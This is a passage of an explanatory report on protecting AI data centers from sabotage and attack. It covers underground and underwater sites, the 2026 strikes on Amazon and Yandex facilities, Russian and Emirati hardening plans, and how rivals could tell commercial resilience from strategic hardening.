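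Rock protects the computers, which are usually the most expensive part of an AI site, but they still need equipment and supplies from outside to run. Lefdal takes its electricity from the regional grid, and its computer halls share power, cooling and network systems. A saboteur who cut the power lines or blocked the cooling water could stop the computers without getting past the rock. But the chips would survive, so the owner could resume work after repairs. After a missile strike on an ordinary campus, the owner might first have to replace thousands of chips.

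### Under the sea

Air-cooled data centers on land have historically used 25% to 40% of their electricity for cooling and ventilation. Cold seawater can provide much of that cooling almost for free. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) review the underwater data centers that companies have built and ask whether a state could train a leading AI model in one.

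Microsoft tried underwater data centers first, in Project Natick. In 2015 it lowered a single rack of servers to the seabed off California, where cooling took only 3% of the power. From 2018 to 2020 it ran a larger capsule off Orkney, Scotland, which held 864 servers and drew 240 kilowatts. The capsule contained dry nitrogen, which prevents corrosion, and no technician could go inside and bump a cable. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about one-eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft ended the project in 2024, and observers widely blame the difficulty of repairing and upgrading sealed hardware.

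Highlander, a Chinese company, now runs the only commercial underwater data centers. It has two modules of about 400 servers each off Hainan and hopes to expand to 100 modules. Its site near Shanghai, which is only partly submerged, was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026 and should reach 24 when complete. An offshore wind farm supplies most of the site's power. The project costs 1.6 billion yuan (about $228 million), according to offshoreWIND.biz's *China Puts ‘World’s First’ Offshore Wind-Powered Underwater Data Centre into Operation* (2026). The developers say it uses 22.8% less electricity and over 90% less land. They also say openly that customers use it to develop language models.

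Training one of the largest models there would be harder. Teague and colleagues consider a cluster equivalent to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and fill 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each. A submarine cable could deliver the power, and the sea could absorb the heat. The main obstacle is repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour.

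Software can handle many interruptions by restarting the work on spare machines. Other faults need a technician to reseat a connector or clean an optical fiber, and nitrogen does not prevent the optical faults. On the seabed, a broken part stays broken until a ship raises the capsule. A state could install many spare chips and links, but Teague and colleagues conclude that this would make sense only if the state mainly wanted to hide the project. Even then, a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be an easier hiding place. A company would have no good commercial reason to build a training cluster of that size underwater.

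Water might keep off small drones, but it leaves a site open to covert sabotage. In an experiment that Teague and colleagues cite, researchers disturbed hard drives with off-the-shelf underwater speakers tuned to about 5 kilohertz, and within minutes forced computers out of a shared storage system. The method would not work on drives without moving parts, but a saboteur could also attack the cable. Governments struggled to establish who caused the 2022 explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines. Sabotage deterrence relies on this kind of deniable attack, so moving an AI project underwater would be a poor way to escape it.

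### Remote sites and linked campuses

Companies often build in remote places because electricity and land are cheap there. A data center under construction at Narvik, in northern Norway, should have 92 megawatts of power for computing by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026). It will run on local hydropower, which costs about half as much as electricity in the most expensive parts of Europe.

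Guizhou, where Tencent dug its tunnels, is one of China's poorest provinces and has attracted data centers with tax breaks and discounted electricity. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) reports that companies have built dozens there as part of a government strategy. One Huawei complex looks like a European town, with a clock tower and an arched bridge. Its appearance is weak evidence of camouflage, since news photographers have published pictures of it. Data Centre Magazine's *Will Guizhou Emerge as China’s AI Data Centre Powerhouse?* describes a new substation that will add 4 gigawatts of capacity for Huawei, Tencent and other operators. That is nearly four times the computing power of New Carlisle, though the operators may never draw all of it.

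Distance might put a site beyond the range of small drones, but long-range missiles could still reach it. A remote campus may also depend on a single transmission line, which would make it easier to disable than a well-connected suburban campus.

A company that needs more electricity may also train one model at several campuses, as Microsoft's fiber network allows. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, in more than one data center. Dividing the work protects the training run, whether or not the company had attacks in mind. Suppose a company trains a model on four equal campuses and a missile strike destroys one. Training stops, but if another campus has a copy of the latest checkpoint, the company can continue on the remaining three, and the rest of the run takes a third longer. With only one campus, it would have to find other computers first. The software that coordinates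 the campuses would still be a shared weak point.

Governments also disperse data centers because they fear attack. After Iran's strikes in 2026, the United Arab Emirates began revising its plan for a single 5-gigawatt campus and will probably spread most of it across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

### Hidden owners and government land

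Companies often keep a project secret while they buy land and negotiate with utilities. Landowners would ask for more money if they knew the buyer was one of the world's richest companies, and competitors could learn where it planned to expand. Companies therefore use subsidiaries with unfamiliar names and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Meta used a subsidiary called Laidley LLC to contract for its Louisiana campus, which it plans to build to more than 2 gigawatts. Amazon's role in the Pecos County campus in Texas became public only through investigative reporting.

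Construction is under way at Narvik, but Epoch AI can still list Nscale only as the likely owner of the chips and Microsoft only as the likely user. A large power draw does not show what a site is for either, because a single cryptocurrency mine in the United States can have a capacity of up to 500 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

Keeping a commercial site's location out of the press may not hide it from a hostile state. The location of Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt first phase of the Emirati campus, was not public in April 2026 when Iran's armed forces released a video with what they claimed was a map showing it. Two people familiar with the matter have since confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

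Companies also look to government land, which can offer large plots and existing power lines. DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* lists 17 proposed campuses among the 35 developments. Much public land has no military use, but in July 2025 the US Energy Department selected four of its own sites for private AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina, which both also host nuclear-weapons work. The department offered existing energy infrastructure and the prospect of faster permits for new power plants.

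A rival could reasonably wonder whether a data center at such a site was really commercial. But government guards would not stop a missile, and nearby military facilities can make a site more dangerous. Al Dhafra, for example, came under attack during the war.

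## Attacks on data centers in 2026 and the protection that followed

Hackers have attacked data centers for decades, but armed forces only recently began to bomb them. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five in the Gulf region by early August 2026. Russia and Ukraine also struck each other's data centers that autumn. The attacks showed how well commercial redundancy holds up against weapons and led governments to plan bunkers and air defenses for civilian sites. These defenses are physically similar to the fortification that states are meant to give up under MAIM.

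### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran fired back at Israel and at Gulf states that host American troops. On the afternoon of March 1, an Amazon Web Services data center in the United Arab Emirates caught fire after being struck by what Amazon at first called only "objects," according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Amazon expected recovery to take at least a day. It later confirmed that drones had struck two of its UAE data centers and that another drone had hit near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting caused more damage.

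About 60 Amazon services went down in the region. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that the outages affected banking, payments and delivery apps. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, points out that the disruption stayed local, while earlier software faults at Amazon caused outages around the world. Unlike a drone, which damages one building, a software fault can affect every building that runs the same program.

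Iran attacked Bahrain again on April 1, striking an Amazon facility, and the interior ministry confirmed a fire (News On AIR, *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain, causes temporary disruption*, 2026). Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three availability zones, and the loss of a second zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). On July 21 Iran fired missiles at the site and said they had destroyed it. Amazon declined to comment, but satellite images showed extensive damage.

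Iran's Fars News Agency said in March that the Bahrain site was a deliberate target and linked the attack to such centers' support for enemy military and intelligence work. According to Fortune, the US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence tasks, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any of it. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, RUSI, a British defense think tank, judges it highly likely that Iran also meant to hit the UAE sites, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data center is a large target.

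Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who claimed the attacks, also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. Most were listed because they helped develop AI or coordinated cloud services across the Middle East (Euronews, 2026). At the end of March the Guards named more "legitimate targets," including G42, the Abu Dhabi company that leads the Emirati AI campus (The Next Web, 2026). They justified the July strike by citing Amazon's services to American military intelligence. They also called it retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*.

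AI work helped put sites on Iran's list, but not for the reason MAIM predicts. Iran's stated complaints were about support for the war against it, not about a bid for dominance. Iran also had an economic motive, since cheap drones could damage an industry in which the Gulf states had invested heavily. Outsiders cannot easily check Iran's claims of military support. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told Goldman that data centers "don't carry a sticker that says, 'Military data here!'" One building can hold both military and commercial data.

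### Which redundancy survived

On September 15, Amazon told customers it could not recover any data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in the UAE zone that had caught fire on March 1. Work continued on the other two UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand," Amazon wrote in a notice quoted in CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain*. Amazon has not disclosed how many customers lost data. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that, according to Amazon, most had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

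The table shows how each layer of protection fared.

| Layer | What happened | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Backup generators | Firefighters in the UAE shut them off along with the main power | No, at the burning site |
| Other zones in the same region | Attacks disrupted at least two zones in each country | Not enough in Bahrain; in the UAE, data in two of the three zones may still be recoverable |
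| Copies in another region | Most customers resumed operations elsewhere | Yes, for customers who had copies or could still make them |

The generators at the burning site may have been in working order. Firefighters presumably shut them off because live electrical equipment is dangerous to people spraying water. A second full set of generators would not have helped, because the fire crew would have shut it off too.

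The zones failed together because they were close together. Amazon keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometers of one another, according to Chan. That separation usually keeps a fire or a local power fault from affecting two zones, but a drone that can cross the Gulf can reach every zone in a small country. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told Chan that Amazon can easily absorb the loss of one data center, but the loss of several may leave too little capacity for the remaining work.

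Only keeping copies far away protected customers well, and they had to arrange this themselves. On the second day of the outage, Amazon advised them to restore their systems from remote backups in another region, preferably in Europe. Keeping copies in two Bahraini zones is a sensible precaution against ordinary failures, but a customer who had paid for this could still have lost both.

An AI developer would probably fare worse than a bank after such an attack. A careful developer would already have saved the model by copying a checkpoint to another continent, but it would also need a huge number of chips to continue training. Amazon's customers could move because its other regions had room for them, but Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity for AI now is. A developer that lost its largest campus might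 keep all its progress and still wait months to resume training at full speed.

This suggests that ordinary redundancy does little to weaken sabotage deterrence, because a rival could still delay a project with a physical strike, even if it could not erase the work. However, the evidence comes from a few cloud sites, where the continuing war probably slowed repairs, and nobody has yet bombed one of the largest training campuses.

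### The exchange between Russia and Ukraine

Russia struck data centers in Kyiv first, and Ukraine began retaliating against Russian data centers in October, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). Within a week, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating cities. Some people with diabetes lost access to the apps that track their blood sugar, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026).

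The struck sites also housed Yandex's three supercomputers. They use American-designed Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace, so the Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set back Russian AI. Industry sources told the newspaper Kommersant that replacing the damaged equipment would take up to six months. Recovery takes longer in a country under export controls because its companies cannot buy chips freely.

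Ukraine then hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in the Saratov region. Later in October, drones attacked facilities of the Federal Tax Service in the Nizhny Novgorod region.

Retaliation explains the timing of the strikes better than a campaign against Russian AI does. The choice of targets does resemble the preventive sabotage that MAIM describes, since Ukraine hit three supercomputers and then an unfinished site with no customers, where a strike could only delay future capacity. But Russia is not a contender for AI dominance. A Kremlin-aligned university puts it three to five years behind the United States and China, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global race. Attacking an unfinished building is also a way to punish an enemy. The supercomputers shared their buildings with the email and payment services,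 so Ukraine could hardly have hit one without the other.

### Russia's three categories

In late October, Kommersant reported that Russia's digital ministry had approved recommendations for protecting data centers from the air. An industry task force under the ministry had sorted critical data centers into three categories according to who would suffer if they failed:

- **K1:** strategic sites whose damage would disrupt government functions for an hour or more
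- **K2:** sites that support economically or socially important systems in a region or industry
- **K3:** corporate sites whose failure would mainly hurt the company itself

The ministry recommends that K1 sites still in planning or construction go underground or into bunkers. It advises operators of existing data centers to make them harder to see from the air and surround them with layered defenses. These would combine physical reinforcement with electronic warfare equipment, which can jam a drone's radio link or navigation signal. The protective structures should keep the cooling, power and computers running. A new coordination center would link operators with the emergency services and the military.

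The recommendations cover both private and state data centers. The Insider reports that some operators had already begun hanging anti-drone netting, and the full set of measures could raise providers' prices by up to 10%. That increase is small enough for many companies to comply, especially while the attacks continue. Industry representatives who spoke to Kommersant generally expected the measures to work, though they were probably thinking of drones, since netting does little against a cruise missile.

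The categories depend on which services an attack would interrupt, not on whether a site is used for AI. A site that only trained models would not obviously qualify as K1, because its failure would not stop any government office from working. It might fall into K3 with other corporate sites. Russia could therefore keep a tax database in a bunker and its best AI computers above ground under a net. An analyst who assumed that governments bury the sites most important to their AI ambitions would misjudge the importance of both.

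### Companies move away and insurers hesitate

Companies in the Gulf have so far relied more on moving computing elsewhere than on fortifying their data centers. Amazon is replacing damaged equipment, but in September it told customers to move to other regions and gave no date for their return, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. It promised Bahraini customers another update in early 2027. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google cannot promise customers that such disruptions will not recur. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and their undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

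Insurance is also harder to get. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told Goldman that some insurers are uncomfortable with certain risks and some clients are reconsidering their projects. Even insured companies cannot transfer all of their risk to insurers. An owner who cannot buy enough insurance has a stronger commercial reason to buy physical protection, and lenders may insist on such protection.

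How much protection can achieve is disputed. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told Goldman that data centers are giant warehouses full of very expensive equipment, and that little can be done to harden them against bombs and drones. That is largely true of existing buildings, because their cooling equipment and transformers are outdoors and their roofs were not designed to withstand such attacks. Designers of new sites have more choice, which may be why Russia recommends bunkers only for strategic sites that are not yet finished. The head of one defense technology company advises commercial firms to coordinate their protection with the military, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims*. That may be sound advice in a war zone, but it would also visibly connect a civilian site to the military.

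### The redesign of the Emirati campus

The most ambitious plans are in the UAE, where officials began reviewing the country's AI projects soon after the first Iranian missiles fell. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in September, four of six people familiar with the matter said they expected officials to disperse the 5-gigawatt campus, which was originally planned to cover 26 square kilometers of Abu Dhabi.

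Some of the computer halls may go underground. Facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, may go inside mountains in the north and northeast. Three sources said the redesign includes electronic jamming equipment and interceptors against drones and missiles. Another source expected blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling. The 1-gigawatt first phase should go ahead at its present site, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Its first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026.

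G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review to meet the security and resilience standards expected of critical infrastructure. The two accounts are compatible, because the first phase can proceed on schedule while officials redesign the rest. But Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, and some of these measures may never be carried out.

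The UAE is also considering underground construction at Dubai's new main airport, according to *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026). This suggests that the government is trying to protect its most valuable infrastructure, not only its AI project, from a neighbor that has already attacked it.

### Why motive is harder to infer after 2026

Before these attacks, commercial owners protected data centers against power cuts and burglars. Almost nobody except a government preparing for war would pay for protection against missiles, though a few small commercial bunkers were exceptions. A new data center with interceptors and a thick concrete roof would therefore have stood out to an analyst.

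A data-center owner in Abu Dhabi or Moscow now has an ordinary business reason to want all of this protection, because missiles and drones, like floods and grid failures, can put a data center out of business. That reason is much weaker in Indiana, where no hostile army is within drone range, so commercial resilience and strategic hardening still differ there. The difference may fade if insurers and customers start asking American operators what they learned from the attacks in the Gulf.

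A hall built to withstand an Iranian missile would be just as hard to destroy with a Chinese or American missile of similar power, so observers cannot infer its purpose from the concrete alone. A government that wanted to shelter an AI project from its rivals could therefore use a real war as an excuse for the construction.

A rival government that is wrong about why a data center was protected may still be right that the site has become harder to disable. Protection added in response to Iran's attacks could make a project less vulnerable to China, even if nobody in Abu Dhabi had thought about China.

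### How China might read the Emirati plan

China has an obvious interest in the campus. To get Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers. The first phase alone would be about as large as the biggest AI site operating in November 2026. The campus's partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42. The site is reportedly close to American troops at Al Dhafra Air Base. If the redesign goes ahead, interceptors and jammers will defend the computers, and some military data may move into a mountain.

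A Chinese analyst could find these facts alarming and interpret them to mean that the United States is placing part of its AI program with an ally and using the Iran war to justify making that part hard to destroy. Under this interpretation, the UAE would supply the land and money, and American companies would supply the chips and models.

The order of events counts against this story. The UAE announced the project in 2025, during a visit by President Trump, and planned to build it as one huge campus in flat desert. A project meant to survive attack would probably not have started that way. The redesign came only after Iran had bombed data centers nearby, and in April Iran threatened the campus itself. The air base is poor evidence that the site is sheltered, because the base was itself a target during the war. OpenAI's commitment is also less firm than the list of partners suggests. OpenAI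 was expected to take a fifth of the campus's capacity but had signed no lease by September, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Tom's Hardware.

China would also keep most of its milder options for sabotage. Interceptors and concrete don't stop hackers or bribed technicians, and the network would still need power lines and fiber between its sites. Extra backup power would reduce the effect of an attack on the grid, and halls for military data would presumably have stricter network security and staff checks. But the redesign mainly protects against bombing, the most extreme form of sabotage, and China would be very reluctant to bomb a country that hosts American forces, with or without a redesign.

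Dispersal would matter more. An attack on the power supply of a single 5-gigawatt campus might stop all of it. If the UAE instead split the remaining 4 gigawatts among eight 500-megawatt sites, the largest site would be the 1-gigawatt first phase, so the same attack would stop at most a fifth of the total capacity. A rival would have to disable several sites to seriously delay a training run, provided the sites could work on it together. If each site served different customers, the network would be an ordinary cloud business in an unusually dangerous place. It is unclear from the reported plans how the sites would be used, and Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not respond to Reuters' questions about the plans.

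## What a rival can observe, and what would tell the two apart

A government that worries about a rival's data center would want to know how large it is, what work it does and how hard it would be to disable. Researchers have studied size most closely, because proposed agreements to limit AI depend on finding the chips. They have written much less about how to judge the protection of a known site.

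### Satellite images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the features its analysts use to recognize AI data centers from above: cooling equipment around a building or on its roof, a row of backup generators alongside, and a substation nearby. Together these usually distinguish a data center from a warehouse or a factory. Because data centers normally have a row of generators, seeing one is almost no evidence that the owner expects an attack.

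Satellite images are good for following construction. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. Sharper commercial images show the number of fans on each cooling unit, from which Epoch AI estimates how much power the computers can use. But this method gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Images can also show whether a building is in use. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* lists a building at Huawei's Horinger site as operational partly because moving fans left colored streaks in the image.

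None of this shows how strong a building is, because a thick concrete slab looks much like a thin one from above once the roof is on. An analyst has the best chance of spotting reinforcement during construction, but only if a satellite takes a sharp image in the right weeks. Local building habits can also mislead. American substations usually stand in the open, but Chinese ones are often inside a rectangular building, which an analyst used to American sites might mistake for a shelter. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, so an analyst could wrongly suspect that the company had hidden them.

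In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place beside a building of perhaps 2,000 square meters. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment could belong to a hospital or a supermarket. The threshold comes from a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. The sites that matter most for sabotage deterrence are far above the threshold anyway, such as the New Carlisle campus, which is about a hundred times as large.

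Infrared images add evidence of activity, because chips that run around the clock keep a building within a narrow range of temperatures. But satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Drones and aircraft could also photograph a building's sides, but a rival would have to fly them through the country's airspace.

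### How much of the world's AI computing outsiders have found

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's public catalog had located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That figure is out of date. It matches the catalog's coverage at its launch in November 2025, when it had 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, the catalog covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity. The estimate for December 3 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The catalog concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States, so a site's absence from it is weak evidence that anyone has hidden the site.

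Chip sales put a rough ceiling on what a state could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten note that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect many of the others to be traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. At a kilowatt each, a million chips would draw about a gigawatt, roughly as much as New Carlisle. But Koopmanschap and Barten think even 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal in one place, although they cannot rule it out.

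Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret buildings. They worry that a state could divide a training run among, for example, 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw only about 6 megawatts, too little for satellites to find it reliably. Chip tracking would help a government count a rival's computers, but it would not show whether the buildings that house them are hardened.

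### Power records, permits and suppliers

Utility records show how much electricity a site draws and how steadily. A data center's load barely changes between day and night, but the same is true of smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation or a way to steal the records.

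Even complete records would be nearly useless for judging a site's protection, because they show what it draws from the grid but not how long it could run without grid power. A campus with its own gas plant may not appear in them at all, even if its owner has nothing to hide.

Permits are the best public evidence about backup power. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit because diesel generators pollute, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. An analyst can compare the total capacity with the site's peak load. Epoch AI finds that the two often match, but that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than they need to run at full load. A grid-connected training site with backup capacity far above its peak load would therefore stand out. But air permits cover emissions, so they may not mention physical hardening such as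 blast doors. Many local governments also don't publish permits online, and builders change their plans.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using suppliers' public statements and private documents to find hidden data centers, which need many specialized components. An order for blast doors would be better evidence of hardening than a photograph of the finished building. Scher and Thiergart add that a secret AI project would be expensive enough to leave a trail of payments. A state that makes its own concrete and doors would leave fewer payments to trace.

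### Listening for underground and underwater sites

Compressors, fans and transformers make noise and shake the ground. Koopmanschap and Barten describe seismic and acoustic sensing as a way to confirm a suspicion, because someone has to place the sensors near the site. It is most useful for underground sites, where cameras can't help, although an operator could mount the machinery on dampers to reduce the vibration. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for detecting underground construction may not, on their own, distinguish a data center from other excavations. A newly detected cavern could be a data center, a military store or a mine.

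Teague and colleagues calculated that the heat from an underwater cluster of 150 to 200 megawatts would usually be undetectable. If 200 megawatts of heat enters a stream of seawater 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep, moving at 0.17 meters per second, the water warms by about 0.3°C, which is within the natural variation at the surface. Coastal currents are usually faster, so the warming would be smaller. In a calm lake the water might warm by 0.7°C or more, which would be easier to notice.

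Sound travels farther, and a floating listening device might detect the transformers, which would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, from 5 to 20 kilometers away. At that range, the device would usually be inside the other country's territorial waters. Wind farms, ships and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so a rival would probably need sonar images of the seabed to be sure of the source.

Construction is much easier to observe. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a cluster would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and one that stopped would attract attention. The steel capsules would come from a few shipyards, which satellites can watch. Repairs would keep bringing ships back to the same spot.

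Teague and colleagues point out that equipment and workers could come and go without attracting notice at a data center disguised as an ordinary industrial building. But once a rival found it, it would be no harder to destroy than any other warehouse. A well-hidden project may therefore be poorly protected, and an analyst who looks only for bunkers would miss it.

### People and their messages

Human sources and intercepted messages can provide direct evidence of why an owner built something. Large AI projects involve many people. According to Baker and colleagues, the technical paper for Google's Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors, and such lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centers. Burying or disguising a site requires even more people, any of whom might talk. But a contractor who pours an unusually thick ceiling may not know why the drawings specified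 it.

Intercepted network traffic is of limited use, because the data that chips exchange during training stays on the site's internal network, which an owner can disconnect from the outside world. Staff messages are a better source. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a spy needs only an undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone to follow most companies' AI projects. An email in which an insurer demands the thick ceiling would be better evidence of a commercial motive than a year of satellite images. As companies tighten their security against thieves, though, a rival may lose access to these messages and could mistake that loss for a sign of hardening. A government that learns the truth from stolen messages may also be unwilling to reveal its evidence, even to calm an ally.

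### Feature by feature

The table compares nine features that an analyst might take as signs of strategic hardening. The ratings in the last column are rough judgments, because nobody outside government has a list of strategically hardened sites to test them against.

| Feature | Ordinary reason | What strategic hardening would add | Visible from outside? | How well it separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
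| Generators | Grid failures | Separate, sheltered groups of generators | Yes, in images and many permits | Poorly |
| Fuel | A day or two without the grid | Weeks of protected supply | Partly; buried tanks are hard to see | Fairly well if the supply is far above normal |
| Fencing and guards | Theft and trespassing | Defenses against commandos and recruited insiders | Fences yes, staff checks no | Poorly |
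| Spare cooling | Breakdowns and repairs | Spares under cover or far from the main units | Outdoor units yes | Poorly, unless the owner has sheltered them |
| Second site | Outages, or a shortage of power at the first | Enough idle chips to take over a training run | Buildings yes, their role no | Poorly |
| Burial | Cheap cooling, an existing mine, secure storage | New, deep halls for hundreds of megawatts | Digging yes, finished halls poorly | Well for a huge new excavation, poorly for a small old mine |
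| Concrete | Fire, storms and heavy racks | Walls and roofs that can withstand particular weapons | Mostly during construction | Fairly well far from any war, poorly near one |
| Air defense | Drones and missiles in a current or expected war | Defenses against a major power's missiles | Launchers and radars often, jammers less so | Well in a peaceful region, poorly in a war zone |
| Secrecy | Land prices and competitors | Deception aimed at foreign intelligence services | Only as missing information | Poorly |

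### Three tests

An analyst can learn more from a feature by applying three tests to it. The attacker test is whether the feature still helps when someone deliberately targets it. The profit test is whether an operator in that place who only wanted to make money would pay for it. The workload test is whether the site's work requires it.

Generators in an open row do badly on the attacker test because a few missiles could destroy them all, while the transformers that Lefdal put in separate halls inside its mountain do well. The result also depends on the kind of attack, since a fence may stop a saboteur but not a missile. A feature that passes the test could weaken a rival's threat, but passing doesn't show why the owner bought it.

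The result of the profit test depends on a site's location, as a rough calculation shows. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, including $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Suppose that hardening a 1-gigawatt site adds $6 billion, and that a successful strike would cost the owner the whole site plus a year's revenue. At the estimate of $100 billion in revenue per gigawatt, the loss would be $138 billion. If the protection always worked and lasted ten years, it would pay for itself once the risk of a strike exceeded about 1 in 230 a year. The risk in Indiana is presumably lower than that, but in the Gulf in 2026 it was clearly higher.

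Real protection would sometimes fail, so the risk would have to be higher to justify the expense. But by the same calculation, the profit test would probably become less useful if AI computing earned more, because owners would have more to lose and a smaller risk would justify a concrete roof.

Some private buyers already pay for extreme protection on a small scale. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* reports that a Kansas bunker company quoted a cryptocurrency firm $64 million for an underground data center with space for executives. At Epoch AI's figure for land, buildings and utilities, $64 million would pay for an ordinary data center of only about 5 megawatts. The profit test also works poorly for state-owned companies, which may build at a loss for reasons unrelated to war, such as bringing jobs to a poor province. Baker and colleagues propose a similar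 check on companies' claims about what they compute. They would be suspicious, for example, if a major AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

The workload test relies on training needing less backup than serving customers does. It only works if the analyst knows which workload the data center runs.

Together, the tests point to commercial resilience at some sites but not others. The 238 generators planned for one of Amazon's Project Rainier data centers would help little against missiles, and a commercial operator would buy them to keep serving customers, so they look like commercial resilience. A new training site deep under Indiana would be hard to attack, unprofitable to build and much better protected than its work required, which would be strong evidence of strategic hardening. The interceptors reportedly planned for the Emirati campus would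 help against an attacker, but a profit-seeking owner might want them too, so the tests can't settle that case.

### The cost and delay of burying a very large site

Large-scale burial is probably the strongest of these signs. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that putting a leading AI data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They don't show how they reached these figures. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a total that high implies either a site of several gigawatts or an enormous added cost for digging.

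The delay would be a serious handicap in a race. Companies now build the largest data centers on empty land in less than two years, according to Epoch AI. If an ordinary site takes two years, a buried one would take six to ten. Epoch AI also finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That pace may not last, but four more years of it would multiply the record by about 28. A buried site could therefore be small by the standards of the year it opened, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that enlarging it would be prohibitively difficult. An owner would accept these drawbacks only if it feared attack more than falling behind.

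Such a project would also be hard to hide during construction. Intacture's builders dug out 63,000 cubic meters of rock for a 5-megawatt data center in the Italian Alps. At the same ratio, a 1-gigawatt site would produce about 12.6 million cubic meters of rock, nearly five times the volume of the Great Pyramid of Giza. Denser racks would need less space, but the spoil heaps would still be visible from orbit for years.

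The estimate matters less where the underground space already exists. Lefdal plans to reach 400 megawatts in an old mine, without the delay of excavating new halls. Russia now recommends underground construction for new strategic data centers, whether or not they do AI work. Burial is therefore strong evidence mainly when the site is new, very large, far from any war and intended for training.

Building a data center underground takes years, which gives a rival time to gather evidence and ask questions. The long construction also creates pressure to act early. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a rival could sabotage the project more easily during construction than after the computers are underground. In those early years, however, the rival may know only that a large excavation is under way.

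### Hidden protection in an ordinary building

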